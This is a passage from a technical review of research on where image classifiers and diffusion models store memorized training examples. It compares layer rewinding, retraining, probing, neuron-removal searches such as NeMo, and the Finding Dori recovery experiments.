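For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. With half of the labels permuted, about 250 images labelled "bicycle" keep their correct label and about 250 receive the label at random. Suppose a unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1 and is on average 0.5 higher for bicycles. The average deviation is then 0.5 for the correctly labelled images and typically about 1/√250, or 0.06, for the randomly labelled ones, so the correct labels contribute about eight times as much.

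In earlier layers, each activation is also multiplied by the sensitivity of the scores to the weight's output. Near the start of training, this sensitivity is about the same for every image, so the same cancellation occurs. The contribution of random labels is inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size.

The cancellation is temporary. As the network fits the correctly labelled images, *P<sub>M</sub>* approaches *P<sub>L</sub>* for them, and their two terms cancel. The remaining error comes increasingly from the mislabelled images, and the network can reduce it only by learning to tell those images apart from the rest.

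Measurements in VGG-16 agreed with the argument. Early in training, the label-dependent gradient was much larger for unpermuted examples than for permuted ones, but later the two groups contributed similar amounts to the total gradient. In AlexNet, permuted examples had a sizeable label-dependent gradient in the last two layers even early in training.

This explains when memorization begins better than where it happens. The cancellation applies to every layer, and the gradients in the early layers of VGG-16 did not vanish while the network was memorizing. Stephenson and colleagues left the abrupt change with depth as an open question.

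### Readable labels and stored labels

Wrong labels unsurprisingly become readable late, since early layers group images largely by appearance, which a wrong label doesn't match. For the output to match the training label, the layers in between have to move the image into that label's group. The nearest-neighbour and manifold measurements show where this move becomes visible, but earlier layers may have supplied information that makes it possible.

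Suppose an early layer represents each image by two numbers. The first is 10 for frogs and 0 for trucks. The second comes from a unit that has learned to output 1 for one frog mislabelled "truck" and 0 for every other image. This frog's activations are (10, 1), much closer to the other frogs at (10, 0) than to the trucks at (0, 0), so a nearest-neighbour vote gives "frog". The next layer subtracts ten times the second number from the first, which gives 0 for this frog, the same as for a truck. The vote therefore gives the wrong label only in the later layer, although the early layer already distinguishes this frog from the others.

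Rewinding the later layer to before it learned the subtraction would turn the answer back to "frog", and so would rewinding the early layer to before it recognized the image. The memorized answer depends on both layers, so undoing it by rewinding one does not show that the other stores nothing. In a real network, rewinding an early layer also disrupts features the network needs for all images, which can hide any benefit from removing what that layer has memorized.

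The rewinding test also measured accuracy on new images, which can recover even if the network still remembers many of its wrong training labels. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* instead tests the mislabelled training images, and finds that rewinding the final layers has little effect on the network's predictions for them.

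## What evidence speaks against the last layers?

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini and colleagues found that returning a network's last layers to an earlier state usually doesn't make it forget memorized labels. It should forget them if those layers stored them. They trained two residual networks (ResNet-9 and ResNet-50) and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In the main experiments, they gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label and trained for 50 epochs. They then examined the networks in three ways, testing one layer at a time or, in the two larger networks, one block of neighbouring layers at a time.

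### Gradients from mislabelled examples

A layer's gradient shows how the next training step will change its weights. If memorization happened mostly in the last layers, one might expect mislabelled examples to dominate the gradient there. Maini and colleagues computed each layer's gradient separately for the clean and the mislabelled examples, and adjusted its length for the number of weights in the layer.

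In every layer, the mislabelled 10% of the examples contributed about as much as all the clean examples together, or roughly ten times as much per example. Even when just 1% of the labels were wrong, the mislabelled examples contributed only slightly less than the clean ones.

The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, stayed below −0.75 in all layers of ResNet-9 for most of epochs 10 to 30.

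This is weak evidence against the last layers, because the same pattern would appear wherever the labels were stored. The gradients from the clean and mislabelled examples add up to the total gradient, which training drives towards zero. If the clean examples contribute 1.0 to the gradient of some weight and the total is 0.1, the mislabelled examples must contribute −0.9, whether they make up a tenth of the data or a hundredth. Maini and colleagues found that the total was much smaller than either part.

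A gradient also measures how much the loss would change if a layer's weights changed, not what the layer ends up storing. Stephenson and colleagues, who argue that memorization happens mainly in the last layers, saw a similar balance late in training.

### Rewinding layers and checking the wrong labels

Layer rewinding is a more direct test. Maini and colleagues reset one layer or block at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. They then measured how many mislabelled training images the network still gave their wrong labels, and how many clean ones it still labelled correctly.

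Until epoch 30, the networks gave the assigned wrong label to fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Yet a trained network with a single layer rewound to before epoch 30 could still reproduce the wrong labels, and rewinding the final layers had little effect. The rest of the network was evidently enough to preserve most of what it had memorized after that point. (Elsewhere the paper dates the memorization to epochs 10 to 30. If the 20% figure is right, much of it happened later than the period for which the gradients' directions were compared.)

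The critical layers varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth mattered most on MNIST. A standard ResNet-50 has four such groups, so on MNIST the critical group was apparently the last one before the output layer. The results count against the claim that memorization always happens in the last layers, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does.

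The layers that were critical for mislabelled examples also tended to be critical for clean ones, so rewinding them may simply have damaged features that the network needs for every image. Layers also learn at different speeds, so the same rewind can undo more of the training in some layers than in others.

### Retraining a layer on clean examples

To avoid these problems, Maini and colleagues reset one layer of ResNet-9 to its starting weights, froze the other layers, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The layer was not trained on those labels after its reset, so the information needed to produce them must have been in the other layers.

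This test can show that a layer is redundant for memorization, but not that it is necessary. Suppose a layer receives the numbers (10, 10) for every correctly labelled frog and (0, 0) for every correctly labelled truck. For one frog mislabelled "truck", it receives (10, 0), because an earlier layer has learned to suppress the second number for that image.

The rules "frog if the first number is above 5" and "frog if the second number is above 5" both fit the clean images perfectly. If retraining finds the second rule, the wrong label comes back, which shows that the layer did not have to store anything about this frog. If retraining finds the first rule, the wrong label is lost, but that doesn't mean the layer was necessary, since the second rule would have fit the same clean images and kept the wrong label.

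Similarly, on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% while Maini and colleagues retrained the fifth layer, but fell below 10% by the end. This temporary peak shows that weights learned from clean examples alone can recover most of the wrong labels.

The last layers could each be redundant individually and still be necessary as a group. If two layers each hold enough information to produce a wrong label, the network would still produce that label after either layer is reset, but not after both are.

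The late-layer account predicts that retraining the output layer will succeed. Stephenson and colleagues found that mislabelled images move into the groups of their assigned labels over the last few layers. The mislabelled frog is already among the trucks when it reaches the output layer, so an output layer trained only on clean images will classify it as a truck. A stricter test of their account would reset the last several layers together.

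### Atypical examples

Maini and colleagues repeated the tests on atypical examples without label noise. They counted an example as atypical if its C-score was below 0.5, which roughly means that networks trained without it get it wrong more often than not. They report about 5,000 such examples in MNIST and 1,000 in CIFAR-10, though these numbers may be reversed, since CIFAR-10 is the harder dataset.

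Atypical examples contributed about as much to the gradient as the far more numerous typical ones. The rewinding results again pointed to several layers. When any single layer of ResNet-9 was retrained on typical examples only, accuracy on the atypical ones also reached 100%. Networks that have never seen the atypical images usually get them wrong, so the frozen layers must have supplied the information that the retrained layer lacked.

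The paper concludes that memorization is even more dispersed for atypical examples than for mislabelled ones, for which layers 4 and 5 "were important". But by the paper's own argument, failed retraining can't show that those two layers were important. The atypical examples may also have been easier to recover because their labels are correct. What a layer learns from typical frogs helps somewhat in classifying an unusual frog correctly, but not in predicting the label "truck" for a mislabelled frog.

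### True labels inside networks that fitted wrong ones

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) also challenge the late-layer account in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They asked whether a network that has fitted wrong labels still holds the information needed to classify new images correctly. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on five image datasets, with 20% to 100% of the labels randomized. Most of the networks fitted at least 99% of their training labels.

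Their method uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and leaves the network's weights unchanged. For each class, they collected the activations of all training images with that label, including the wrongly labelled ones, and computed the principal components that covered 99% of the variation. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose components best capture the direction of its activations. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), the same two researchers show that this is equivalent to

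$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_c\sum_j (x\cdot p^c_j)^2$$

where *x* is the vector of activations and *p<sup>c</sup><sub>j</sub>* is the *j*th component for class *c*, scaled to length 1. If frogs have the single component (1, 0) and trucks have (0, 1), an image with activations (3, 1) scores 9 for "frog" and 1 for "truck".

The table shows test accuracy for four of the networks with 80% of the training labels randomized. The probe columns show accuracy at the layer where the probe did best. One probe used the same partly random labels as the network, and the other used the true labels, which the network never received.

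| Network and dataset | Network trained on true labels | Network trained on 80% random labels | Probe using the training labels | Probe using true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.7% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

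With 20% to 80% of the labels randomized, a probe using the training labels beat the network on at least one layer in every case except ResNet-18 at 20%. The figures are somewhat inflated because Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its test accuracy.

A probe can do this well with mostly wrong labels because the correct digit is still the most common one under each label. With ten classes and 80% of the labels randomized, 28% of the images labelled "7" are sevens, and each other digit makes up only about 8%. A probe that summarizes each class by its main directions can benefit from this difference, while a network trained to fit every label also has to fit the wrong ones.

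Some of the probe's accuracy comes from the images themselves, not from anything the network learned. Ketha and Ramaswamy also applied the probe to networks with random, untrained weights. The trained networks usually did better on at least one layer, but the fully connected network trained on MNIST with 80% random labels did not. The most striking result in the table, the rise from 32% to 83%, is therefore not evidence that training gave the hidden layers useful features. The probes using true labels provide better evidence, because every trained network in those tests had at least one layer that beat its untrained counterpart.

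Probing a layer can also improve accuracy on new images without correcting the wrong labels of the training images. In AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels randomized, the probe raised test accuracy from 20.5% to 31.4%. When Ketha and Ramaswamy used a probe of this kind to relabel the training images, it corrected only 0.4% of the wrong labels. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it corrected 91%.

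The AlexNet result doesn't prove that the layer had stored the wrong labels, since the probe itself can memorize. A probe built from randomized labels also reproduced many wrong labels on an AlexNet trained only on correct ones.

### Does this contradict the late-layer account?

Ketha and Ramaswamy present their results as challenging the view that memorization destroys a network's ability to generalize. They also describe the rewinding experiment of Stephenson and colleagues backwards, as if rewinding early layers, rather than late ones, had restored test accuracy.

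Stephenson and colleagues also found that the early layers still grouped mislabelled images by their correct classes after the network had memorized the wrong labels, so the two accounts differ mainly about the last hidden layers. In the fully connected network on MNIST, the probe remained accurate there, whereas according to the late-layer account, those layers mix the true classes together again.

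In the 2026 paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy tested the output layer by replacing its weights with one vector per class and setting its biases to zero. Each vector was the main direction of that class's activations in the last hidden layer, with classes again defined by the partly random training labels. In most networks, this raised test accuracy without further training. Much of the lost accuracy in those networks therefore came from how the output layer used the features, not from the loss of the features themselves.

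In ResNet-18, by contrast, no probe on the later layers did better than the network itself, so replacing the output weights did not help. Probes on the early layers did better than the network, but when many labels were random, some of those layers already gave good results before training. This fits the late-layer account well, since the true labels were easier to recover from the early layers than from the late ones.

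The replacement did not permanently repair the networks. When Ketha and Ramaswamy made it at epoch 40 and continued training on the same labels, test accuracy often fell again. These results come from single runs. Ketha and Ramaswamy also measured only test accuracy after the replacement, so it is unknown how many wrong training labels the edited networks still reproduced.

### Why the rewinding results differ

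The two rewinding results can both be true of one network, since Stephenson and colleagues measured accuracy on new images and Maini and colleagues measured wrong labels retained on training images. The experiments also differed in several other ways:

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
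| Datasets | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN |
| Labels randomized | 50% in the main experiments | 10% in the main experiments |
| Training | Up to 1,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Main outcome after rewinding | Accuracy on new images | Wrong and correct labels retained on training images |

All the networks that Maini and colleagues used have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so information can get around a damaged layer. VGG-16 has none, so everything has to pass through each layer. This could make single layers look more important in VGG-16, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Stephenson and colleagues also saw test accuracy recover when they rewound either of the final two layers of ResNet-18, which has skip connections.

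At the batch sizes used, 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 5,000 weight updates, while 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 take about 49,000. The longer training on CIFAR-100 may have given the last layers more time to change in ways that hurt test accuracy.

Rewinding can restore test accuracy only if memorization has lowered it. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiments, ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% with true labels, 67% with 20% of the labels randomized, and 34% with 60% randomized. A network trained with 10% of its labels randomized therefore has much less accuracy to regain than one trained with 50% randomized.

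### Readable, necessary and stored

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: where a wrong label becomes readable, which layer's removal destroys it, and which layers changed to store it.

In image classifiers, wrong labels usually become readable in late layers, but a label can be readable in a layer without being stored there. Becker and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a separate prediction layer after each block of a vision transformer to predict extra random labels. The prediction layer after the first block got almost none of these labels right, while those after the later blocks got many right. The transformer had never been trained on the random labels, so none of its blocks could have stored them. Its later blocks represented the images in a way that made arbitrary labels easier to attach.

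In general, no single layer is essential. The rewinding and retraining results show that networks can often reproduce wrong labels without the late training of one particular layer, even one near the output. They are much weaker evidence about removing several layers at once.

The hardest question is which layers changed to store the wrong labels. Gradients show only which layers training was pushing to change, and rewinding a layer undoes everything it learned after a certain epoch, including what it learned from clean examples. A better method is to train a second network with the same starting weights and data order but only correct labels, then swap layers between the two. The swap mainly changes what the layers learned from the wrong labels.

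### Several tests on the same networks

Dankers and Titov made this comparison in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, using text instead of images. They took four 12-layer language models already trained on general text and trained them further on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In each task, 15% of the training examples had a wrong label. They then compared layer swapping, retraining on clean examples, gradients and probes.

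Swapping any one layer with its twin usually made the model lose fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two cases described in detail, completely undoing the memorization required swapping 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that no single layer holds the wrong labels, and extends it by testing groups of layers. Replacing the bottom six layers prevented the wrong labels in all tasks, while replacing the top six did so in only a few.

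In the same models, a probe trained to tell mislabelled examples from clean ones pointed to deeper layers than swapping and retraining layers did. This supports the idea that studies reading labels from a network's layers and studies removing layers disagree partly because they measure different things.

Dankers and Titov also tested the methods on models in which they had let only two chosen layers learn from the mislabelled data, so they knew which layers the methods should identify. Swapping and retraining identified those layers almost perfectly. For gradients and probes, the top-ranked layer was correct only a little over 60% of the time. The test somewhat favours swapping and retraining, because they also work on whole layers, but it is a good reason to give less weight to gradients and probes when the methods conflict.

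Memorization also involved deeper layers in tasks on which the models generalized better. The ResNet-50 results fit this pattern, since image classifiers generalize better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and the critical layers were deeper on MNIST. But the pattern doesn't explain the whole disagreement about image classifiers, because Stephenson and colleagues found the clearest signs of memorization in late layers on CIFAR-100, where generalization is much harder than on MNIST.

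## Can the memorization of one example be traced to particular neurons?

Tests on whole layers can miss a small group of neurons spread across several layers, so researchers have looked for individual neurons that a memorized item depends on. They can often find a few neurons whose removal stops the network from producing the item, but there is much less evidence that those neurons store it.

### Removing neurons until the label changes

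In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, then studied 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean training images. For each image, they set one unit's activation to zero, then another, until the network predicted a different class. At each step, they chose the unit with

$$(l^*,j^*)=\arg\max_{l,j}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_l}\Big(\ell(\bar F(x_i),y_i)-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}(S,\bar F)\Big)\Big]_j$$

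Here *l* is the layer, *j* is the unit's position in it, and *θ<sub>l</sub>* are the layer's weights. The first term in the round brackets is the loss on the image being studied. The second is the average loss on the training set, estimated from a random batch. The search therefore favours units that affect the loss on this image but not on others.

A gradient gives the effect of a small change in a weight on the loss, which can differ from the effect of removing the weight. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) adapted the search by multiplying each weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting the weight to zero. For example, if a weight is 2 and its gradient is −0.5, removing it should raise the loss by about 1.

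The bar over *F* means that Maini and colleagues averaged the network's output over five copies of the image with different random noise. They did this because of adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the network changes its answer. A search guided by gradients could exploit the same weakness and find removals that change the answer only for one exact set of pixel values. Averaging requires the removals to work for slightly different versions of the image too.

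Maini and colleagues averaged the number of removals for each image over 30 training runs. Mislabelled images needed 5.1 removals on average, compared with 15.7 for clean images. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. These numbers are upper bounds, because a search that picks the best unit at each step does not always find the smallest group of units that would work.

The units were spread over several layers, and their distribution was similar for clean and mislabelled images. This fits the finding that no single layer is usually essential. Maini and colleagues concluded that memorization is confined to a few neurons in different layers.

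Maini and colleagues also used the number of removals to detect wrong labels, with an AUC of 0.89. This means that a randomly chosen mislabelled image will need fewer removals than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. But methods that don't examine individual neurons do about as well. They report an AUC of 0.87 for a method based on how early the network learns an image, and 0.93 for one based on how quickly it forgets the image when training continues without it. Good detection is therefore not evidence that the search has found where the label is stored.

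### Could small margins explain the difference?

An image near the decision boundary, where the network is almost undecided between two classes, will change class after a few removals wherever its label is stored. Suppose each active unit adds one point to the score of either "frog" or "truck":

| | Correctly labelled frog | Frog mislabelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Units supporting the training label | 20 | 20 |
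| Units supporting the other class | 4 | 15 |
| Margin | 16 | 5 |
| Removals needed to change the answer | 17 | 6 |

Each label depends on 20 units. The frog mislabelled "truck" needs fewer removals only because it still looks like a frog, so 15 units oppose its training label. After six removals, 14 units still support "truck", one fewer than the number that oppose it.

This objection to the neuron search does not seem to have been published, but its two premises have published support. One is that mislabelled images have smaller margins. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 20% wrong labels and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. They measured each training image's distance, in pixel values, to the decision boundary. Mislabelled images were significantly closer to it than clean images in the same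 network, whatever the network's size.

They explain this by the distance between images with different labels. A frog mislabelled "truck" is surrounded by images labelled "frog". If the network fits all of these labels, a boundary has to pass between this frog and its nearest neighbour with a different label, so the frog's margin can't exceed the distance between them. On MNIST, the images with the smallest margins tended to be close to images with other labels, but the pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10.

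The other premise is that a small margin makes an answer easier to change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that if a change flips a prediction, then

$$\gamma\le|\Delta_{\hat y}|+\max_{j\neq\hat y}|\Delta_j|$$

where *γ* is the original margin between class scores, *ŷ* is the original prediction and Δ is the change in each score. The theorem is about altered images, but the proof uses only the scores, so it also holds when the change comes from removing units. For the correctly labelled frog, the two changes must add up to at least 16, compared with 5 for the mislabelled one.

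Neither result proves that margins explain the whole difference between 5.1 and 15.7. Theunissen and colleagues measured distances between images, not margins in the layers where units were removed. Also, removing one unit can change the scores much more than removing another. A better test would compare mislabelled and clean images with equal margins. If the mislabelled images still needed fewer removals, that would be good evidence of localization.

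Maini and colleagues also found that the network's accuracy on the rest of the training set was about ten points higher after they removed the units for a mislabelled image than after they removed the units for a clean one. This suggests that the units for a wrong label are less important to other images. But the search removed only about a third as many units for mislabelled images, which should do less damage anyway. And since 90% of the training images were clean, overall accuracy is little help in telling whether the removals also changed the network's answers for other mislabelled images.

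*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes the memorization of rare groups of examples to a small set of "critical neurons", and *FairDropout* (2025) applies Maini and colleagues' search to rare groups in a dataset of celebrity faces. Images from rare groups may also be closer to the decision boundary, so these comparisons need to control for margins.

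### Confining memorization by design

Maini and colleagues also showed that they could choose which units a network uses to memorize. Their method, *example-tied dropout*, divides the units of each layer into two groups. "Generalization" units are active for every training image. The method assigns each image a fixed subset of the remaining "memorization" units, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the method switches off all the memorization units.

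The generalization units receive updates from every image, so they tend to learn patterns that many images share. An image's memorization units can learn what is specific to that image without affecting images that don't use those units. The method therefore confines memorization to a group of units, but many images have to share each one because there are far fewer channels than training images.

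The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-9 networks trained with 10% wrong labels, with the memorization units switched on and then off. For mislabelled images, accuracy is the share that the networks classify as their assigned wrong label.

| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Clean training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
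| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The remaining 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to what we'd expect from a network that had never seen the wrong labels. With the memorization units off, the network gets 17.3% of test images wrong. A wrong label picked at random from the nine incorrect classes would match about one in nine of these errors, or about 1.9% of all images. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN, also close to the measured values.

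Most of the clean images that the network no longer got right were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset, the kinds of image a network would have to memorize. But the generalization units probably still memorized some images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still about eight points higher on clean training images than on test images, compared with about 21 points higher with all units on.

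With more generalization units, the network kept more of its accuracy on clean images but also more of the wrong labels. In one set of networks, as the share of generalization units rose from 10% to 60%, accuracy on clean training images rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, and the share of wrong labels retained rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

This is good evidence that training *can* confine memorization to chosen units, and *Memorization Sinks* (2025) extends the idea to language models. But it doesn't show that ordinary training confines memorization this way. In an ordinary network, every unit is available to every image, so nothing forces shared patterns and individual answers into different units. Limiting the number of active units doesn't force them apart either. Maini and colleagues found that networks trained with standard dropout, or with only 40% of their weights, still fitted more than 99% of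 the wrong labels.

### Units that respond to one image

Researchers can look for memorizing units without using labels. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) studies self-supervised learning, which trains a network, called an encoder, on unlabelled images. The encoder typically learns to produce similar outputs for differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same image. It has memorized an image if its outputs for those versions are closer together than they would be if the image had not been in the training set.

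To measure this in each layer, Wang and colleagues compared encoders trained with and without the image:

$$\text{LayerMem}=\frac{d_{\text{without}}-d_{\text{with}}}{d_{\text{without}}+d_{\text{with}}}$$

where *d* is the average distance between the layer's outputs for two versions of the image. If the distance is 3 without the image and 1 with it, the score is 0.5. They then averaged the scores over many images.

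In a ResNet-9 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.09 in the first layer to 0.31 in the eighth, increasing by about 0.03 from each layer to the next. The score accumulates because each layer's output depends on all the layers before it, so higher scores in later layers don't show that memorization happens late. For the 50 most memorized images, the score reached 0.82 in the eighth layer, and the increases were again spread over the whole encoder.

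Wang and colleagues measured memorization in single units with UnitMem, which applies the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues to single images instead of classes. It takes the training image that activates a unit most and compares the unit's average activation for versions of that image with its average for all other images. A unit that responds to only one image scores 1.

Units with high scores appeared in every layer, including the first. Most units in the self-supervised encoder were more selective for single images than for classes, whereas most units in the later layers of a network trained on labels were more selective for classes. This difference is plausible because self-supervised training rewards telling images apart, while training on labels rewards grouping them by class.

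UnitMem is weaker evidence of memorization than LayerMem because it does not compare the unit with one trained without the image. An unusual image might strongly activate a unit even if the encoder had never seen it. Two results reduce this concern. The images that activated the highest-scoring units also tended to be the most memorized, as measured by comparison with encoders trained without them. Average UnitMem also fell when Wang and colleagues trained encoders with differential privacy, which limits each training image's influence, although some units still scored high.

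They also tested UnitMem by training two chosen units further on a single image, and both units' scores rose. This shows that UnitMem detects selectivity that an experimenter has created, but not that a naturally selective unit stores the image it responds to.

Removing units also left the question open, because the test measured how well the encoder's outputs separate classes, not whether the encoder had forgotten particular images. With all units in place, a simple classifier using those outputs reached 70.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem lowered this to 49.2%, compared with 56.8% for random units and 62.6% for those with the lowest scores. The selective units were therefore more useful than others, unlike the class-selective units that Morcos and colleagues studied.

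### Neurons that trigger memorized images

Image generators offer a more direct test, because they can reproduce a training image. Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*, which learns to predict the noise added to training images. To generate an image, it starts from random noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into a set of numbers called an *embedding*, which enters the model through its cross-attention layers.

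For most prompts, the model produces different images from different starting noise, but for a memorized prompt it produces nearly the same image each time. In *verbatim* memorization, the output is an almost exact copy of a training image. In *template* memorization, the model copies only part of a training image, such as the background or an object, and the rest varies.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 memorized prompts. Their method, NeMo, first measures how similar the model's initial denoising step is for different starting noise. If the similarity is above a threshold based on ordinary prompts, the prompt counts as memorized. The search then has two stages:

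1. **Collect candidates.** NeMo switches off neurons whose activation for the prompt is far from their average for ordinary prompts. It starts with those at least five standard deviations away and gradually lowers this limit until the similarity falls below the threshold. It also adds the neurons with the highest activations if necessary.
2. **Discard unnecessary neurons.** NeMo switches the candidates back on, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time. It keeps only those whose return would push the similarity above the threshold again.

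The median number of neurons was 4 for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. Without the second stage, the medians were 26.5 and 674.5. A single neuron was enough for 28 verbatim prompts, but about a third of the template prompts involved 50 or more.

A similarity score of 1 means that two images match, and a score above 0.7 counts as a copy. Switching off the neurons lowered the typical score between verbatim outputs and their training images from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Image quality for ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 750 neurons switched off.

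The evidence for template prompts is weaker. The outputs' similarity to the training images was only 0.04 to begin with, because the measure compares whole images and misses partial copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore compared the outputs before and after switching off the neurons, and found large changes. But an output can change while the copied part remains. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the foreground and background separately and found that partial copies, especially of the foreground, persisted after NeMo and after another pruning method.

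Some of the neurons also seem too general to store a particular image. One was linked to pictures of people and another to podcast covers, and together they accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. Di and colleagues also found that a single prompt can produce matches for many different training images, as many as 17 when they generated 20 images from each prompt.

NeMo searches only certain parts of the cross-attention layers, so it can't show that the rest of the model is unimportant. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose these parts because switching off neurons in the convolutional layers had not stopped the copying. They also say the neurons they found only trigger the copying, which other parts of the model then carry out. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, describing single neurons as responsible for memorizing particular training images.

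### Recovering images after pruning

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), by the full five-person *Finding NeMo* team and a new lead author, tested whether the images were really gone. It also tested the pruning method from *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024). This method, based on the earlier Wanda technique, scores individual weights by their size and the activity passing through them, then removes those with the highest scores for memorized prompts.

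After pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the embedding of the original prompt by gradient descent for 50 steps to make the model reproduce the training image. The resulting embedding doesn't have to correspond to any text a person could write. The table shows the share of verbatim images for which at least one of ten outputs was a copy.

| Images and model | Original prompt | Adjusted embedding |
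|---|---|---|
| Memorized images, no pruning | 98% | not applicable |
| Memorized images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized images, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Non-memorized images, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

With enough steps, the adjusted embedding can itself supply the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues could reliably reproduce arbitrary images after more than 500 steps. But 50 steps were not enough for images the model had not memorized, whereas a single step recovered 73% of the memorized images after pruning with NeMo. The pruned model must therefore still have contained much of the information needed to reproduce them.

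Results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar, with 100% of the tested images recovered after NeMo and 53% after Wanda. In version 1.4, removing 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of the usual 1% prevented recovery, but it badly damaged the model's ability to generate other images.

### Is locality an illusion?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and conclude that memorization in these models is not local at all. They started from 100 random embeddings and adjusted each one until it reproduced the same memorized image. The final embeddings were widely scattered, and in the layers that NeMo searches, their activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different memorized images.

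The two pruning methods also selected different weights depending on which embedding triggered the image. For Wanda, the overlap between two selections was below 60% in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 80% except in the first layer, where it was about 60%. But NeMo's high figures are misleading, because Kowalczuk and colleagues counted two empty selections as perfect agreement, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers.

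These results show that neither method finds a stable location for an image, but they are weaker evidence that no such location exists. The layers that NeMo searches compute their activations directly from the embedding, so different embeddings produce different activations there. An image could still be stored in a smaller part of the model that all of these embeddings activate.

Average differences across a layer could also hide a small group of shared units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and two embeddings produce activations that differ by 1 in every unit. The distance between them is √1,000, or about 31.6. If ten of those units stored the image and responded identically to both embeddings, the distance would be √990, or about 31.5. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found large differences in other layers, but this measure would be unlikely to reveal such a group in any layer.

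They also fine-tuned all the model's weights to produce different images in response to the adjusted embeddings. After five epochs, new adjusted embeddings could recover only 2% of the memorized images, and image quality for other prompts did not suffer. So removing memorized images works much better when the whole model can change. Each image could still have been stored in a small, unknown location, because fine-tuning could have changed that location along with everything else.

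*Finding Dori* gives strong evidence that the neurons that NeMo identifies do not store the images, but it does not rule out that some other small part of the model does. No direct rebuttal of the paper seems to have appeared.

### Blocking access and removing storage

A neuron can be necessary for producing a memorized item without storing it. The neurons NeMo identifies seem to be of this kind, because another embedding can still lead to the image even when they are switched off. Switching off a neuron and trying only the original prompt can't show whether the neuron stores the item or only helps retrieve it.

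The neuron search in classifiers has the same limitation. It stops as soon as the network predicts any other class, and it tests only noisy copies of the original image. In the example of the mislabelled frog, removing six units leaves 14 that support "truck" and 15 that support "frog". If a different crop of the same photograph activated two fewer of the "frog" units, the network would predict "truck" again.

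Researchers could test this by removing the units and then searching for alterations to the image that restore its wrong label. They would need a control like the one for non-memorized images in *Finding Dori*, because small alterations can often make a classifier give almost any label. The wrong label should return more easily than it appears in a network that never trained on the mislabeled image.

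Research on *unlearning*, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples, uses a similar standard. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues count examples as unlearned if the network treats them the way a network retrained from scratch without them would. They compared several ways of choosing which weights to change, including the last layers and the channels found by their adaptation of the neuron search. Choosing fixed layers either left too much of the examples' influence or damaged the network too much. A faster method inspired by the neuron search worked better when they reset and retrained the selected weights.

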